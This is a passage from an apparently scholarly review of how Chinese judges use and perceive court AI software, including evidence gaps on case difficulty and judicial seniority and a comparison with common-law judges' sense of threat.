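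The software's limits in difficult cases are better documented than judges' reactions. Shuai argued in 2020 that assistance systems had trouble recognizing and reasoning about cases that were complex, attracted wide public attention, or raised new legal problems. If judges know this, they probably use the tools less in such cases, which fits the research on the 206 system. The conversations in Shenzhen suggest that language models may have reversed this pattern for drafting.

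Judges under time pressure need the most help in difficult cases, where they also have the strongest reason to check the software's output. They could therefore use the software more in these cases while trusting it less, and a count of uses would not show their distrust.

There is even less evidence on seniority. Junior judges may rely more on software because they have less experience to set against it. The Shenzhen court apparently considered its hearing outlines most useful to less experienced judges. But experienced judges may instead be the ones who rely on software more, since they can quickly spot a bad draft and may feel safer using the software. Zhang Nan and colleagues interviewed people with one to 36 years of service but did not compare the most junior with the most senior.

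The county court's leaders had assigned the largest number of experienced judges to enforcement, the division that gained least from the technology. In a survey of the whole court, senior judges might rate the software lower only because more of them worked where it helped least. Researchers would have to compare junior and senior judges within the same division to avoid this error.

The problem extends beyond China. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, finds large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary. The available studies suggest that such advice has so far had modest effects at most. If differences between junior and senior judges are also modest, a study would need a large sample to detect them.

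### Judges who do not feel threatened

In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue that Chinese judges do not see AI as a threat, while judges in common-law countries do. A common-law judge's authority rests partly on discretion and the power to decide what earlier rulings mean. Software that standardizes decisions limits that discretion, and software that invents a precedent interferes with the record the judge's authority comes from. Chinese judges hold their authority as state officials, so a tool the state provides takes much less away from them. Lim and Akdemir compare common-law judges to architects and Chinese judges to civil engineers who carry out a central plan.

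Lim and Akdemir also give practical reasons for Chinese judges to welcome the software. Courts have too few judges for their caseloads, and some basic-level courts in poorer regions lack judges with formal legal training. Software gives these courts the same reference points as other courts. They add that a judge who follows an officially approved tool can direct blame towards "the system", which makes following it the safest choice. The SPC's rules do not provide this protection, so whether a judge avoids blame would depend on how superiors and the public react to a mistake.

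The argument is compatible with distrust of particular outputs. A judge can doubt that a tool's answer is likely to be right whether or not AI threatens the judge's authority to decide. An engineer who accepts the architect's plan can still reject a faulty measurement, much as the judges in city C did when they swapped their court's search system for a commercial one. Lim and Akdemir's point about blame also gives judges a reason to follow a tool they distrust, so widespread compliance would fit their account even if many judges doubted the tools.

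Other evidence suggests that some Chinese judges feel at least some threat from the tools. Judges in Jiangsu came close to complaining about lost authority when they spoke of "multiple-choice justice". People inside the courts also worried that drafting tools could influence the decision itself. Judges may resent software that limits what they can write, even if they welcome software that finds a missing document.

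Lim and Akdemir also have different kinds of evidence for the two groups. For common-law judges they can quote published opinions, such as those rebuking lawyers who cited cases invented by AI. These opinions concern lawyers' filings, and Lim and Akdemir note that American courts have been far more tolerant of risk scores that affect a defendant's liberty. For China they draw on guidelines, policy documents and scholarship. On invented content, for example, they quote scholars writing in the national procuratorate's newspaper, who treat it as a technical problem to manage. American judges can denounce AI in a ruling, but Chinese judges have few places to criticize a platform that the SPC promotes, so their lack of public objections is weak evidence that they have none.

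Papagianneas (2024) was more cautious about what documents can show in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a doctoral dissertation that also relies entirely on them. It argues that digital systems place judges in an "iron cage" of monitoring, but states that "nothing can be said about the perceptions or experiences" of judges or litigants. Papagianneas left it to later researchers to find out how judges see this monitoring and whether it has changed how they decide cases.
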